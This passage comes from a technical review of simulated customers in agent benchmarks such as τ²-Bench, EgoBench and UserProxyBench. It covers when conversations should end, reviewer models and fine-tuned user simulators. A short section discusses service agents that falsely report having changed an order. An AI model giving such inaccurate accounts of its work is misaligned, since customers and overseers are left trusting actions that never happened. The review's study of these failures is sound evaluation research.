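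*TRACE BENCH* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, has its simulated user attach the relevant lines of dialogue to each entry in its record. The benchmark tests how well a model plays a fictional character or other role, so the record is a checklist of the role's requirements instead of the steps of a shopping task. The user model updates the checklist through a tool that accepts only certain fields and labels. A simulated customer could similarly attach the agent's confirmation to each finished step. If it marked a bottle of wine as added when the agent had only offered to add it, anyone checking the record could see the mistake from the quoted line.

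## Deciding when the conversation is over

A simulated customer with an accurate record of its steps still has to decide when to end the conversation. It should send the stop signal only after it has raised everything in its brief and the agent has nothing left to do. It can check its own requests against the brief, but it usually has to rely on the agent's messages to know what the agent has done, because it can't see the database or the tool calls.

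Conversations often end before the simulated user has raised every part of its task. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) compares several trained user models on this measure. By the end of a conversation, UserLM-8b had raised 68% of the task's subgoals on average, a newer fine-tuned model 80%, and the best model 90%.

### Leaving too early or too late

The retail policy in *τ²-Bench* makes the simulated customer more likely to end the conversation too early. Before changing the database, the agent has to list the details of the change and get an explicit "yes". That "yes" is often the last thing the brief requires the customer to say, but the agent hasn't made the change yet.

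Suppose a customer wants a different version of one item in a pending order. The agent describes the replacement, gives the price difference and asks whether to go ahead. The customer agrees, thanks the agent and adds the stop signal to the same message. The program then ends the episode before the agent can call the tool to make the change. The database stays the same and the agent scores 0, although it did everything right. *CUEing User Simulators* includes a retail conversation that ended this way, with one item still to be modified.

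The program could give the agent one more turn after the stop signal. That would fix this episode, but it wouldn't help if the tool returned an error and the agent needed another decision from the customer, as happened with Yusuf Rossi's second exchange.

John Smith, the simulated telecom customer whose phone had no service, continued the conversation slightly too long. After reinserting the SIM card, he reported full signal, said the issue seemed resolved and thanked the agent. His brief was complete, but he sent the stop signal only after the agent had wished him a good day and he had thanked it again. The extra exchange didn't affect the score, which depends only on the state of the phone. Extra messages are more harmful when they contain requests, as in the runs where a customer booked a taxi and then asked for the remaining car models.

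A simulated customer can also decide to stop but send the wrong signal. The program looks for an exact string, so a plain "bye" or the right word with the wrong punctuation around it doesn't end the episode. Zheng and colleagues have their judge treat a missing or malformed string as a mechanical error and a premature stop as an error about the goal. The distinction is useful because more tolerant software could fix many malformed strings but not a customer's misjudgement.

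### When the agent's report is false

Suppose the agent tells the customer that it has changed the item, but it hasn't. A retail customer can't check, so it ends the conversation, and the agent fails the test because the database is wrong. This score is fair because the customer acted sensibly on what it was told, and a real customer would probably have left too.

An episode can fail because the agent said it had changed an item when it hadn't, or because the customer left when the agent had only promised the change. The database and the score are the same in both cases, but in the second the customer is to blame. In *τ²-Bench*, an agent can't send a message and call a tool in the same turn, so an agent that writes "I'll change that now" needs another turn to do it. The customer has to reply with something like "OK, thanks" and wait. Anyone reviewing a failed episode should check whether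 the agent's last message reported a finished action or only announced one.

Some false reports are honest mistakes. Shi and colleagues plant defects in the business's software in certain *τ^τ-Bench* tasks. One kind makes an operation time out after it has changed the database, so an agent may report a failure that didn't happen. The customer might then ask for the same change again or move to an unnecessary fallback. Another kind makes an operation seem complete while it is still running, so the customer may leave before it finishes.

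Customers with their own tools can check whether the problem is fixed, rather than end the conversation just because the agent says the phone works. Under his brief, John should consider the issue resolved when his status bar shows a signal, and call another tool if the first one doesn't return the updated status. In another telecom brief from Barres and colleagues, the customer should be satisfied only when a speed test shows excellent internet speed.

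A simulated retail customer could ask the agent to read back the order before ending the conversation. This would expose some of the agent's false reports, but it would also prompt the agent to look at the order again and correct its mistake. Many real customers wouldn't ask, so the agent's score might be too high.

### Strings, tool calls and outside limits

In τ-bench, the customer has to send the stop string as a separate message. A customer that follows this rule has to say "yes" to a change, read the agent's reply and only then stop. EgoBench's customer also sends a fixed string when it has no steps left.

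The *τ²-Bench* guidelines don't require a separate message. This may have contributed to the critical errors in which customers agreed to something and immediately left, but Barres and colleagues did not test the two rules against each other.

The three separate ending signals make it easier to see why an episode ended. For example, if the simulated customer signals that its brief has too little information, the developer should check the brief before blaming the agent.

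A simulated customer can also leave too early by sending the transfer signal prematurely, as reviewers found in telecom. The retail policy has the agent call a transfer tool and then send a fixed message, "YOU ARE BEING TRANSFERRED TO A HUMAN AGENT. PLEASE HOLD ON." A customer who waited for a message like this would avoid the problem.

The stop signal can also be a tool call, so the program doesn't have to search the customer's text for an exact string. If the customer can't call a tool and send a message in the same turn, it also can't say "yes" and end the conversation at once. But it could still call the tool after the agent promises to do something and before the agent does it, so this design prevents only one form of early termination.

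Shim and colleagues add a second check, using a prompt called the Ending Verifier to determine whether the customer has ended the conversation, and "Please go ahead" doesn't count as an ending.

A simulated customer could also fill in a field on every turn to record whether it has achieved its goal, which would force it to compare the conversation with its brief before writing anything. *DarwinTOD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dialogue system in which a simulated user critiques each of the system's replies. In the main experiments, however, the user's next line comes from a recorded dialogue, so the results can't show whether assessing every reply helps a simulated customer stop at the right time.

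The agent can decide instead. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents a benchmark of business tasks in which the agent ends the episode with a completion marker or a tool call, and the simulated user can't end it. The agent has the advantage of seeing its own tool results, but it doesn't have the customer's brief, so it may finish the first request and end the episode before the customer has mentioned the second. It will also end the episode if it wrongly judges that it has succeeded.

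Most benchmarks set an outside limit in case nobody stops:

- Yao and colleagues allowed the agent 30 actions in the original τ-bench experiments, counting both messages and tool calls.
- Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Now, Use Later*, allow 20 turns per session in a test of whether assistants ask about preferences they will need later.
- *One Success Isn't Reliability* allows the user ten messages after the opening request, with a separate limit on the agent's actions.

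A limit on agent actions can end even a short conversation if the agent looks up many records. The reference solutions to Zhao and colleagues' payment tasks average more than 100 agent tool calls, so a limit of 30 would make a typical task impossible. A limit on customer messages avoids this problem, but it can cut off a customer who reveals information slowly. *One Success Isn't Reliability* also records when an episode reaches this limit, which helps developers find customers who kept repeating themselves.

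A program with access to the database can sometimes end an episode before either side notices a problem. Zeng and colleagues require an exact match with a target database, so if an agent makes a wrong change that it can't undo, the rest of the conversation can't improve its score. Ending the episode there saves money, especially in training, but the developer doesn't find out whether the agent would have admitted its mistake.

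### When the right answer is no

The *τ²-Bench* guidelines have the customer end the conversation when its goal is satisfied. Taken literally, this gives the customer no way to stop if the policy forbids its request, because its goal isn't satisfied, nobody has transferred it, and its brief contains enough information to continue. It may keep asking until it reaches the turn limit.

The instruction for ending the conversation works better if it requires every request to be settled. A request is settled when the agent has reported doing it, or when the agent has refused and the customer has tried every fallback in its brief.

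Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) come close to this definition in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They used *τ²-Bench* to test a program that blocks agents from breaking a company's policy, and they expanded the simulated customer's guidelines because early exits were making success rates vary. Under the new guidelines, a task is complete only when the agent has reported the actual outcome, whether a success, a failure or a transfer. The customer must not send any of the three ending signals in a message that authorises or requests an action, or asks a question. If the agent promises to do something, the customer has to wait for confirmation.

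This wording allows a conversation to end with a refusal, but it doesn't mention fallbacks. A customer could stop after the first refusal and claim that the agent had reported a failure, so the rule has to work together with the brief. The table shows how this would apply to Ivan Hernandez, who wants to cancel an air purifier or, failing that, his whole order, but only if the refund goes to a gift card.

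| What the agent has just done | What Ivan should do | Should he send the stop signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Reported that the order has not shipped | Ask to cancel the purifier | No |
| Refused to cancel the purifier alone | Ask to cancel the whole order | No, he still has a fallback |
| Offered to cancel the order and refund a gift card | Agree | No, the agent hasn't acted yet |
| Promised to cancel the order now | Wait for confirmation | No |
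| Reported the cancellation and the gift card refund | Thank the agent | Yes, even if the report is false |
| Refused to refund a gift card | Say he doesn't want to cancel | Yes, the agent has nothing left to do |

In the last row, Ivan could decline and end the conversation in the same message, because he isn't asking the agent for anything. Under τ-bench's rule, he would still have to send the stop signal in a separate message.

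Ivan doesn't know the shop's policy, so he can't tell whether a refusal is correct and should react the same way if it is mistaken. If the agent should have made the change, the final database will be wrong and the agent will fail the test. A customer who argues also tests whether the agent gives in under pressure. That is worth testing, but the brief should specify how many times the customer objects and when to give up.

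Early termination can also raise an agent's score in these tasks. If Ivan should end up keeping his order, he could leave after asking about delivery, before the agent has to refuse anything, and the database would still match the expected result. Palumbo and colleagues point out that retail scores in *τ²-Bench* depend on the database and, for some tasks, on statements about what happened in the conversation. Only a check of those statements could reveal that the agent never faced the difficult request.

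### Developers' changes to the prompt

Companies that publish *τ²-Bench* scores have also tried to prevent wrong endings. In the methodology notes to its Claude Sonnet 4.5 announcement, Anthropic reports adding text to the telecom customer's prompt because the customer sometimes ended the conversation incorrectly. It also added instructions to the agent's airline and telecom policies to address Claude's known failures. The telecom score therefore reflects changes to both the customer and the agent, and the announcement doesn't include the wording of either change.

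The Chinese company Z.ai reports a similar change in its model card for *GLM-5* (2026). The company made "a small prompt adjustment" in retail and telecom to avoid failures caused by customers leaving too early. Z.ai doesn't say whether it adjusted the customer's prompt or the agent's, or whether the other models' scores in its comparison table come from runs with the same adjustment.

Preventing wrong endings should make a score a better measure of the agent. The difficulty is in comparing it with scores from the original prompt, which may be lower partly because of the customer's mistakes. In Barres and colleagues' review, 3 of 50 telecom conversations (6%) had a wrong ending that made success impossible. Suppose a new prompt prevented all of these endings, and the agent then succeeded in 90% of the affected conversations. Its telecom score would rise by

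0.06 × 0.90 = 0.054,

or 5.4 percentage points. In a plain average of the retail, airline and telecom scores, this would be worth 1.8 points. Z.ai lists overall scores of 89.7 for GLM-5, 90.7 for Gemini 3 Pro and 91.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, so a change of that size could alter the ranking.

This estimate is rough because it comes from three errors by an older customer model, GPT-4.1. A newer model may leave early less often and gain less from a better prompt. Still, a difference of one or two points between published scores is weak evidence that one agent is better, unless both developers used the same customer model and prompt.

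Palumbo and colleagues dealt with this problem within their own study by printing the new wording and using it both with and without their policy enforcement. They did not run the original guidelines for comparison, so the new wording's effect on early exits is unknown.

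## Reviewing each message and training models for the role

A simulated customer can break its rules even when the prompt is carefully worded, and the service agent will respond to whatever the customer sends. Developers can have a second model call review each message before the agent sees it, or they can train a model to play the customer so that good behaviour depends less on the prompt. Both methods have raised fidelity scores, but in most of these studies the judge that produced the scores had also guided the review or the training.

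### EgoBench's reviewer

EgoBench splits the customer's work among three model calls. The Actor writes the message, following the step procedure. The Evaluator reviews it, and the Summarizer updates the running summary after the agent replies.

The Evaluator passes or fails each message on each of four criteria. The table illustrates them with the student who has $10 and wants two bottles of green mineral water, or one if $10 is not enough for two.

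| Criterion | What the Evaluator checks | A reply that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Role consistency | The customer asks for help and doesn't provide it | It offers to complete the purchase for the agent |
| Instruction following | The message keeps the relevant details of the brief, invents none and leaves existing cart items alone | It confirms a brand that the agent suggests and the brief doesn't mention |
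| Resilience | The customer resists persuasion and lets the agent apply any conditions | It agrees to pay extra for a larger bottle |
| Contextual robustness | The customer corrects the agent's mistakes and returns to the task after a digression | The agent gets its user ID and the colour of the water wrong, and it replies, "Yes, you are right" |

Liu and colleagues print pseudocode for the loop. On each turn:

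1. The Actor drafts a message from the brief, the video description, the summary and the agent's last reply.
2. The Evaluator scores the draft, using the brief, the summary and the agent's last reply.
3. If the draft passes all four criteria, the program sends it.
4. If it fails any of them, the Evaluator adds a one-sentence suggestion and the Actor rewrites the draft.
5. The Evaluator scores the rewrite, and the program sends it whatever the score.

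The second score apparently only goes into the log, so a rewrite that repeats the mistake or makes a new one would still reach the agent. A developer could use this score to request another rewrite or discard the episode.

Another weakness of the pseudocode is that it clears the rejected draft and the suggestion only when a later draft passes at the first attempt. Both are therefore still in the Actor's prompt at the start of the next turn, and the difficult customer's prompt requires the Actor to revise the old draft whenever these fields are filled in. If the program works as printed, a customer whose draft failed on one turn begins the next by revising that draft. This is another possible reason why the difficult customer asked twice, in almost the same words, whether its wines were bitter.

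The Evaluator can't catch every mistake. It doesn't receive the video description, so it can't check what the customer says about the video, such as the claim that the second bottle was black. Its criteria also leave out the rule of one step per turn, which may be why the wine shopper could request a search and a tax calculation in one message.

It catches only some early exits. A message that both requests an action and gives the stop signal fails, which should prevent many of the early exits described in the previous section. But a stop signal on its own gets full marks, even if the customer still has half of its brief left to raise. EgoBench's fidelity scores come from the same criteria, so they don't count this kind of early exit.

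### Repeated rewrites and whole-conversation checks

*DuetSim* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses two language models, one to write the user's messages and one to check them and give feedback on unsuitable ones. Luo and colleagues divided the work because they were concerned that a single model might not work steadily towards a goal with many constraints. They report that the messages were varied and accurate, and that people preferred them.

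Lee and colleagues check the simulated user twice in their hospital-records benchmark. During the conversation, a verifier accepts or rejects each draft of the simulated user's message. If a draft is rejected, another model call produces an explanation of the problem and a revision, which goes back to the verifier. This can repeat several times, with each revision building on the last.

After the conversation, a validator reads the whole transcript and triggers the reruns mentioned earlier. The program adds the validator's explanation to a list of previous mistakes and includes that list in the prompts for verifying and rewriting messages on the next attempt.

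Lee and colleagues found that rewriting a message to correct one kind of error could introduce another, because the cheaper models they used to simulate the user often couldn't follow all the rules at once. For example, one simulated user needs a count of recent patients whose relatives have had breast cancer, limited to admissions from the last 90 days. If the verifier rejected a message for leaving out the 90 days, the user might put the entire request into the rewrite, which would break the rule against revealing everything at once. Lee and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

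They checked the validator by reading 100 conversations and found that it had wrongly rejected valid behaviour in 10% of cases and missed an error in 9%. Most of the missed errors were small, such as a user who left without asking the agent to double-check, and none made the task invalid.

Lee and colleagues argue that a wrong rejection does not affect the agent's score, since it only leads to a rerun. This is true if rejections don't depend on how the agent behaves. But a user may be more likely to omit a condition when the agent doesn't ask about it. Discarding those conversations would then favour agents that ask too few questions.

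The list of previous mistakes may also leak details of the correct database query, which the simulated user must not see. If the validator's explanation mentions such a detail, the detail enters the prompt for rewriting the user's messages, and the simulated user may pass it on to the agent.

### Fine-tuning on real customers

A model can also learn the role from examples. Sekulić and colleagues built a simulator called DAUS by fine-tuning Llama-2, an open model, on conversations between people and a dialogue system. They trained one version on phone calls in the car industry and another on MultiWOZ. Each training set contained 2,500 conversations, each with a description of the person's goal.

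DAUS was trained on conversations split into turns. For each turn, the model received the goal and the conversation so far, and learned to produce what the person said next. To save computing power, the training used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The main version of DAUS has 13 billion parameters.

For the car-industry version, an expert wrote eight goals that involved booking, cancelling or rescheduling an appointment. Each simulator had 100 conversations per goal with the company's own dialogue system. The table compares DAUS with two models that Sekulić and colleagues only prompted, with two example conversations each. One of these models is the Llama-2 model that DAUS is based on, before fine-tuning.

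| Measure | Llama-2, prompted (%) | Flan-T5, prompted (%) | DAUS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 36 | 46 | 51 |
| Success rate | 15 | 27 | 40 |
| Correct type of request | 68.9 | 70.9 | 99.5 |
| Correct car details | 80.2 | 65.6 | 99.0 |
| Correct transport choice | 8.0 | 39.2 | 80.7 |

The transport choice is, for example, whether the customer leaves the car at the dealership or waits there during the service. Prompted Llama-2 almost always got this wrong, perhaps because it hadn't learned the dialogue system's terms. Fine-tuning corrected most of these errors. DAUS still succeeded in only 40% of conversations, but it nearly always made the right type of request for the right car, so the dialogue system probably caused many of the remaining failures.

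DAUS also outperformed the prompted models on MultiWOZ. Although it was trained on conversations with real people, its messages in the car-industry test averaged 1.7 words, compared with 3.4 in the recorded calls.

The method requires thousands of conversations from the right business, each with a known goal. A company about to launch its first service agent won't have these. Even an established company may have transcripts but no record of what each customer originally wanted or would have accepted.

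### Training on the status of each goal

Mehri and colleagues avoid this requirement by generating the training conversations. Their method, User Goal State Tracking (UGST), divides a brief into parts and records the status of each part after every turn.

| Part of the goal | Example | Initial status | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | You live in New York | Aligned | Misaligned for good after one contradiction |
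| Behavioural rule | You reveal little about yourself | Aligned | Misaligned for good after one lapse |
| Preference | You prefer an aisle seat | Misaligned | Aligned once the customer expresses it |
| Objective | Book a flight | Incomplete | Attempted, then complete |
| Requirement | Add one checked bag | Incomplete | Attempted, then complete |

"Attempted" means that something outside the customer's control, such as a mistake by the agent, got in the way, and it counts as a success for the customer. The rule for preferences is also lenient, but less sensibly so. A customer who asks for an aisle seat and then drops the request under pressure seems to keep its "aligned" status.

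GPT-4o divides the goal into parts, and another language model, Qwen-2.5-72B, updates them one at a time. Mehri and colleagues use the resulting record in three stages.

The first, steering, gives the customer the latest statuses before it writes each message, much like the running record in an earlier section. This helped most models, but it lowered Gemma-3-27B's average score from 83.0 to 73.9 on a set of difficult goals based on MultiWOZ.

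The second stage teaches smaller models to track the statuses without outside help. Mehri and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B play the customer with steering in 1,000 conversations, half based on retail goals from τ-bench and half on MultiWOZ goals. Before each message, the model wrote out what it had achieved, what remained and how to stay within its profile and rules. They then fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to produce both this reasoning and the message.

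The third stage is reinforcement learning with a method called GRPO. The model writes eight replies to the same conversation, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely. Each reply u earns

R(u) = 0.5 × (I₁ + I₂ + I₃ + I₄ + I₅),

where each I is 1 if the reply satisfies one of the five kinds of goal part and 0 if it doesn't. The highest possible reward is therefore 2.5.

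The table gives the average success rate across the five kinds of part, in percent.

| Stage | Qwen 7B: airline | Qwen 7B: retail | Qwen 7B: MultiWOZ | Llama 8B: airline | Llama 8B: retail | Llama 8B: MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 82.7 | 82.0 | 61.3 | 81.8 | 82.8 | 72.9 |
| Steering | 84.1 | 81.4 | 63.7 | 87.2 | 85.8 | 71.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 89.7 | 79.7 | 72.3 | 87.4 | 83.9 | 73.7 |
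| Reinforcement learning | 91.5 | 83.2 | 75.4 | 91.2 | 85.7 | 80.0 |

The full training raised every average by 1.2 to 14.1 points. Both small models scored slightly above the 90.6 that Llama-3.3-70B reached with an ordinary prompt on the airline tasks, but they still scored below its 87.5 on the retail tasks.

The gains were larger for airline goals, which were absent from the training data, than for retail goals, which made up half of it. This suggests that the models learned something that applies beyond retail, although the airline test has only 50 goals.

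The averages hide a drop in how consistent Llama 8B was with its customer profile. On the MultiWOZ goals, training raised the share of objectives it met from 86.1% to 99.7%, and the share of preferences it expressed from 80.9% to 97.8%, but its consistency with the profile fell from 73.6% to 59.0%. A profile contains facts about the customer, so the trained model pursued its requests more reliably but contradicted those facts more often. This would be a poor trade-off in a task where one such fact determines the right answer. The reward may have contributed, because a reply that contradicts the profile loses 0.5 but can regain it by pursuing an objective.

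### Learning to write the human's side

Naous and colleagues took a different approach with UserLM-8b in *Flipping the Dialogue*, training it on the human side of conversations so that it predicts what the person writes next instead of what the assistant replies. This should reduce habits that models acquire from assistant training, such as excessive helpfulness. But it also gives the model less practice at following a detailed brief, and in the comparison of trained user models mentioned earlier, UserLM-8b raised fewer subgoals than a newer fine-tuned model.

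Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Speaks Louder*, tested how well UserLM-8b could be directed one message at a time. They sorted users' messages into six intents: starting a task, amending it, supplying information, correcting the assistant, setting the style of the conversation, and accepting or closing. They then gave several models the same conversations and asked each to write the next message with a particular intent. UserLM-8b produced the requested intent in 44.9% of cases, compared with 77.3% for GPT-4o.

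Without the request, UserLM-8b matched the intent of the real person's next message in 36.7% of cases. The mismatches aren't necessarily poor imitation, since a person could often reasonably do several things next. The result with the request is more informative, but UserLM-8b had not been trained to follow such requests. Both tests used open-ended chats with AI assistants, so they don't show how it would handle a customer-service brief.

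Wang and colleagues also trained their own model, UserIDA, which produced the requested intent 86.6% of the time. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 444,635 messages that people had written to chatbots, each labelled with its intent. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that addresses the kind of exchange seen in UGST.

If a reward simply adds points for quality and points for obeying the instruction, a very fluent reply can outscore an obedient one. Wang and colleagues prevent this within each group of candidate replies. Let q be a reply's quality score. They calculate

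Δ = max(0, highest q among disobedient replies − lowest q among obedient replies + 0.10)

and subtract Δ from every disobedient reply. Suppose two obedient replies have scores of 0.30 and 0.45, and two disobedient ones have 0.50 and 0.20. Then Δ = 0.50 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.30, and the disobedient scores fall to 0.20 and −0.10. Both obedient replies now rank higher, and the better of them still earns more. If none of the candidates is obedient, the scores stay as they are, because the group contains nothing better to prefer.

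A similar reward could help train a simulated customer that accepts store credit when its brief requires a refund. Its acceptance may be polite and fluent, but the right intent at that point is to correct the agent. Training would still need a way to choose the intent for each turn, perhaps a program that tracks the state of the brief in a structured form.

### How review and training compare

EgoBench is the only one of these benchmarks that reports results for both review and training. Liu and colleagues score every customer message on the Evaluator's four criteria and count an episode as successful only if every message passes all of them:

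All Success = (1/N) Σ_d Π_m Π_t s(d, m, t),

where N is the number of episodes and s is 1 if message t in episode d passes criterion m, and 0 otherwise. One failed message brings the product for its episode to 0. The table gives the percentage of episodes without a failure.

| Customer | Role | Instructions | Resilience | Context | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 98.22 | 71.22 | 85.67 | 80.40 | 66.85 |
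| Qwen3-32B, trained | 99.62 | 90.02 | 99.16 | 94.61 | 85.02 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.69 | 91.05 | 95.09 | 96.56 | 89.35 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, with review | 98.94 | 98.71 | 98.10 | 99.42 | 97.72 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 98.86 | 95.33 | 99.82 | 98.85 | 94.03 |
| GPT-5.6-luna, with review | 99.93 | 96.79 | 99.83 | 99.66 | 96.76 |

Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on correct messages from the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. They then applied reinforcement learning, starting from 1,308 incorrect messages. The share of episodes with at least one failure fell from 33.2% to 15.0%.

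Adding the Evaluator and the Summarizer cut failures from 10.7% to 2.3% of episodes with Qwen3.5-397B (by 79%) and from 6.0% to 3.2% with GPT-5.6-luna (by 46%). Because the two were added together, some of this improvement may come from the running summary rather than the Evaluator's reviews.

These figures can't show whether review works better than training, because no model received both treatments and a small model with many failures may respond differently than a large one with few. Testing Qwen3-32B with review, and then with both review and training, would answer the question for that model. In the table, the trained small model still failed more often than the large model without review, so a developer who can afford the larger model may not need to train the smaller one.

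Most of the improvement came from instruction following. Qwen3.5-397B failed to follow instructions in 9.0% of episodes without review and 1.3% with it. With review, its most common failures were in resilience, at 1.9%. GPT-5.6-luna almost never failed on resilience, with or without review, so how easily a simulated customer gives in may depend largely on the model. Nearly all of GPT-5.6-luna's remaining failures were in instruction following.

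Liu and colleagues don't report the number of episodes behind these percentages or their margins of error. The difference of about one point between the two reviewed customers may therefore be due to chance.

### The cost of extra calls

An ordinary simulated customer needs one model call per message. EgoBench's normally needs three, for the Actor, the Evaluator and the Summarizer. A failed draft adds two more, one for the rewrite and one for the second score. If a share f of drafts fails, the average is

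3 + 2f

calls per turn. With f at 2%, this is 3.04, so almost all the extra cost comes from checking messages that were already acceptable. The customer also has to wait for the verdict on every draft, which slows the conversation down.

Steering with UGST can take much more computation because it updates the status of each part of the goal separately. A goal with eight parts needs eight updates per turn, or 80 over ten turns. Mehri and colleagues call this computationally expensive, which is one reason to train a model to do the tracking itself. Training takes a lot of computation up front, but afterwards the small model needs only one call per message, though it also has to write out its reasoning.

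In a benchmark, the extra calls may be affordable. Lee and colleagues put the cost of the simulated user and validator at about $0.004 for a simpler task and $0.007 for a harder one. Over five runs of all 366 tasks, that comes to about $8.50 out of a total of roughly $95 with o4-mini as the agent. Training an agent may require many thousands of conversations, which makes a small model trained to play the customer more attractive, provided it is faithful enough.

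### When the reviewer also gives the marks

EgoBench's fidelity scores come from a language model with the same instructions as the Evaluator. If the model gives the same verdict each time, any draft that passes review will also pass scoring, and the only failures left will be rewrites that didn't satisfy the Evaluator. The 97.72% therefore largely measures how often a simulated customer satisfies the Evaluator within two attempts. Mistakes that the Evaluator doesn't recognise aren't counted in the scores before or after review.

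The published dialogues contain several such candidates, described earlier: the wrong bottle colour, the request for "the cheaper one" that left out the quantity, and the price comparison that a customer made itself. Each message either passed review or went out after a failed rewrite. Liu and colleagues did not choose these dialogues to measure the customer's errors, so the dialogues can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they are a reason to doubt that the true rate is as low as 2.3%.

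Liu and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether a customer may choose its own fallback, as the earlier example of the student with $10 showed. A model trained on verdicts on this question could learn whichever reading the judge happens to apply.

Training raises the same difficulty as review. The Evaluator's instructions describe its scores as rewards for reinforcement learning, so the trained Qwen3-32B probably learned from the same kind of score that was later used to measure its improvement. Mehri and colleagues also use UGST for both the reward and the final score. Human annotators agreed with 85.7% of the statuses the language model assigned, which is reasonable, but the remaining disagreement makes a gain of one to three points in retail hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues used a single model to label the training data, decide which replies were obedient and measure the results.

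A different judge would help, though two language models may overlook the same mistakes. Human reviewers could read a sample of messages without knowing which customer wrote them, as long as they also had the brief and, in EgoBench's case, the video. A program can detect some errors without a judge. Sekulić and colleagues evaluated DAUS with a program that compared the details mentioned in each conversation with those in the goal, so DAUS's improvement can't come from learning to score well with a language-model judge. The scripted travel workflows described earlier allow an even stricter check, which would also catch a customer that stopped early.

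## What the simulated customer does to an agent's score and training

When a simulated customer makes a mistake, the service agent may fail a task it handled well, or pass one without doing the part the task was meant to test. To measure this effect, Jain and Sandhu kept one service agent fixed, changed only the model playing the customer, and scored the agent and the customer separately.

### One agent and seven customers

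The UserProxyBench benchmark uses 375 tasks from the *τ²-Bench* software: 114 in telecom, 114 in retail, 97 in banking and 50 in airline. GPT-5.5 was always the agent, and seven models each played the customer once in every task.

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria for each task, using the brief, the standing rules, the customer's tools and one sample conversation, which served only to show what situations could come up. Each criterion had to quote the passage it was based on, concern only the customer, and be something a transcript could show to be false. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the criteria. Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations, one criterion at a time, without knowing which model had played the customer. The 2,141 criteria cover four kinds of failure: unsupported statements, premature disclosure, goal drift, and withholding information or skipping actions the agent asked for.

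The User Fidelity Score (UFS) is the share of episodes in which the customer passed every criterion that applied:

UFS = (1/N) Σ_i Π_j 1[c_ij passes],

where N is the number of episodes and c_ij is criterion j for episode i. The bracket is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, as in EgoBench's fidelity score. There are 5.7 criteria per task on average. A customer that passed each one 97% of the time, independently, would score about 0.97^5.7 ≈ 0.84.

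The table gives averages over the four businesses.

| Customer model | Agent's mean reward | UFS | Customer's cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | .796 | .864 | $0.0558 |
| Gemma-31B | .737 | .845 | $0.0175 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .784 | .778 | $0.1841 |
| Gemma-26B | .720 | .759 | $0.0147 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | .720 | .752 | $0.0063 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | .779 | .612 | $0.0249 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | .644 | .599 | $0.0144 |

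The same agent's mean reward ranged from .644 to .796, a gap of 15.2 points, depending on which model played the customer. In retail the gap was nearly 30 points. The agent failed about four in ten retail tasks when GPT-5.4-mini played the customer and about one in nine when Gemini-3.5-Flash did. In banking the choice of customer made little difference, perhaps because the agent failed more than half of the tasks with every customer.

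With one attempt per task, each average has a standard error of roughly two points. The gap between the highest and lowest rewards is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between Gemma-31B and GPT-4.1-mini could be.

The agent didn't always score higher with a more faithful simulated customer. As the customer, Qwen3.6-35B broke at least one rule in nearly 40% of episodes, yet the agent did almost as well with it as with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In telecom, the agent's reward was .947 with both Sonnet and GPT-4.1-mini, although Sonnet's fidelity score was .474 and GPT-4.1-mini's was .737.

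### Why premature disclosure hardly changes the score

The customer committed a violation in 24.4% of the episodes in which the agent succeeded. Most of these successes would probably have happened anyway. Premature disclosure was the most common failure, and it lowered the agent's pass rate by only 4.3 points on average. Each comparison covered one customer model in one business, and in more than half of them the agent passed slightly more often when the customer had disclosed something early. Goal drift was much rarer but lowered the pass rate by 51.5 points.

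The reward depends mainly on the final state of the database, so the simulated customer's mistakes affect the score mostly when they change that state. The order is the same whether the customer volunteers a zip code or waits to be asked, but the database will be wrong if the customer drops a request or accepts the wrong product.

Premature disclosure reduces the agent's work. For example, a telecom customer who announces that airplane mode is on has done part of the diagnosis. In successful episodes, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the customer had disclosed too much, and the direction was the same with all seven simulated customers. Jain and Sandhu don't say whether they compared episodes from the same tasks, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of task in which customers tend to say too much.

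When a simulated customer discloses information too early, the reward overstates the agent's ability to identify a customer or find a fault. This does almost no harm if the developer only wants to know how often the agent leaves the database in the right state.

To interpret the fidelity score, readers also need to know which kinds of failure lie behind it. When Jain and Sandhu removed the disclosure criteria, Qwen3.6-35B rose from sixth place to third and Gemma-26B fell from fourth to last. Qwen's main weakness was disclosing too much, which may be why the agent did so well with it.

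### Paying for a more faithful customer

Jain and Sandhu suggest choosing a minimum fidelity score and then using the cheapest model that reaches it. That model is GPT-4.1-mini for a minimum of .75, Gemma-31B for .84, and Gemini-3.5-Flash for .86. Gemini-3.5-Flash costs 3.2 times as much as Gemma-31B. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-35B and GPT-5.4-mini are never the best choice, because another model is both cheaper and more faithful.

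These costs are negligible in a test of a few hundred tasks but matter more in training. Running 1,000 tasks 64 times each would cost about $1,100 with Gemma-31B as the customer and $3,600 with Gemini-3.5-Flash. The more expensive model may not be worth it, since the two fidelity scores differ by only 1.9 points, which is less than the margin of error.

Sonnet ran without extended thinking because the software didn't pass on the setting, while GPT-5.4-mini ran with high reasoning effort, so the comparison doesn't quite show both models at their best.

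A larger weakness is that the same model wrote and applied the grading criteria, and only one person audited the result, reading ten tasks in full and 50 further criteria and judgements. A separate check in telecom suggests that the grading misses some errors. There, a program checks whether the customer made the changes to its phone that the task requires. At least one change was missing in 54 of 658 conversations, and in 23 of those the customer passed every criterion. The agent may never have asked for some of these changes, but in 20 of the 54 conversations the customer passed a criterion that directly concerned the missing change.

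### Why rankings can hold when scores move

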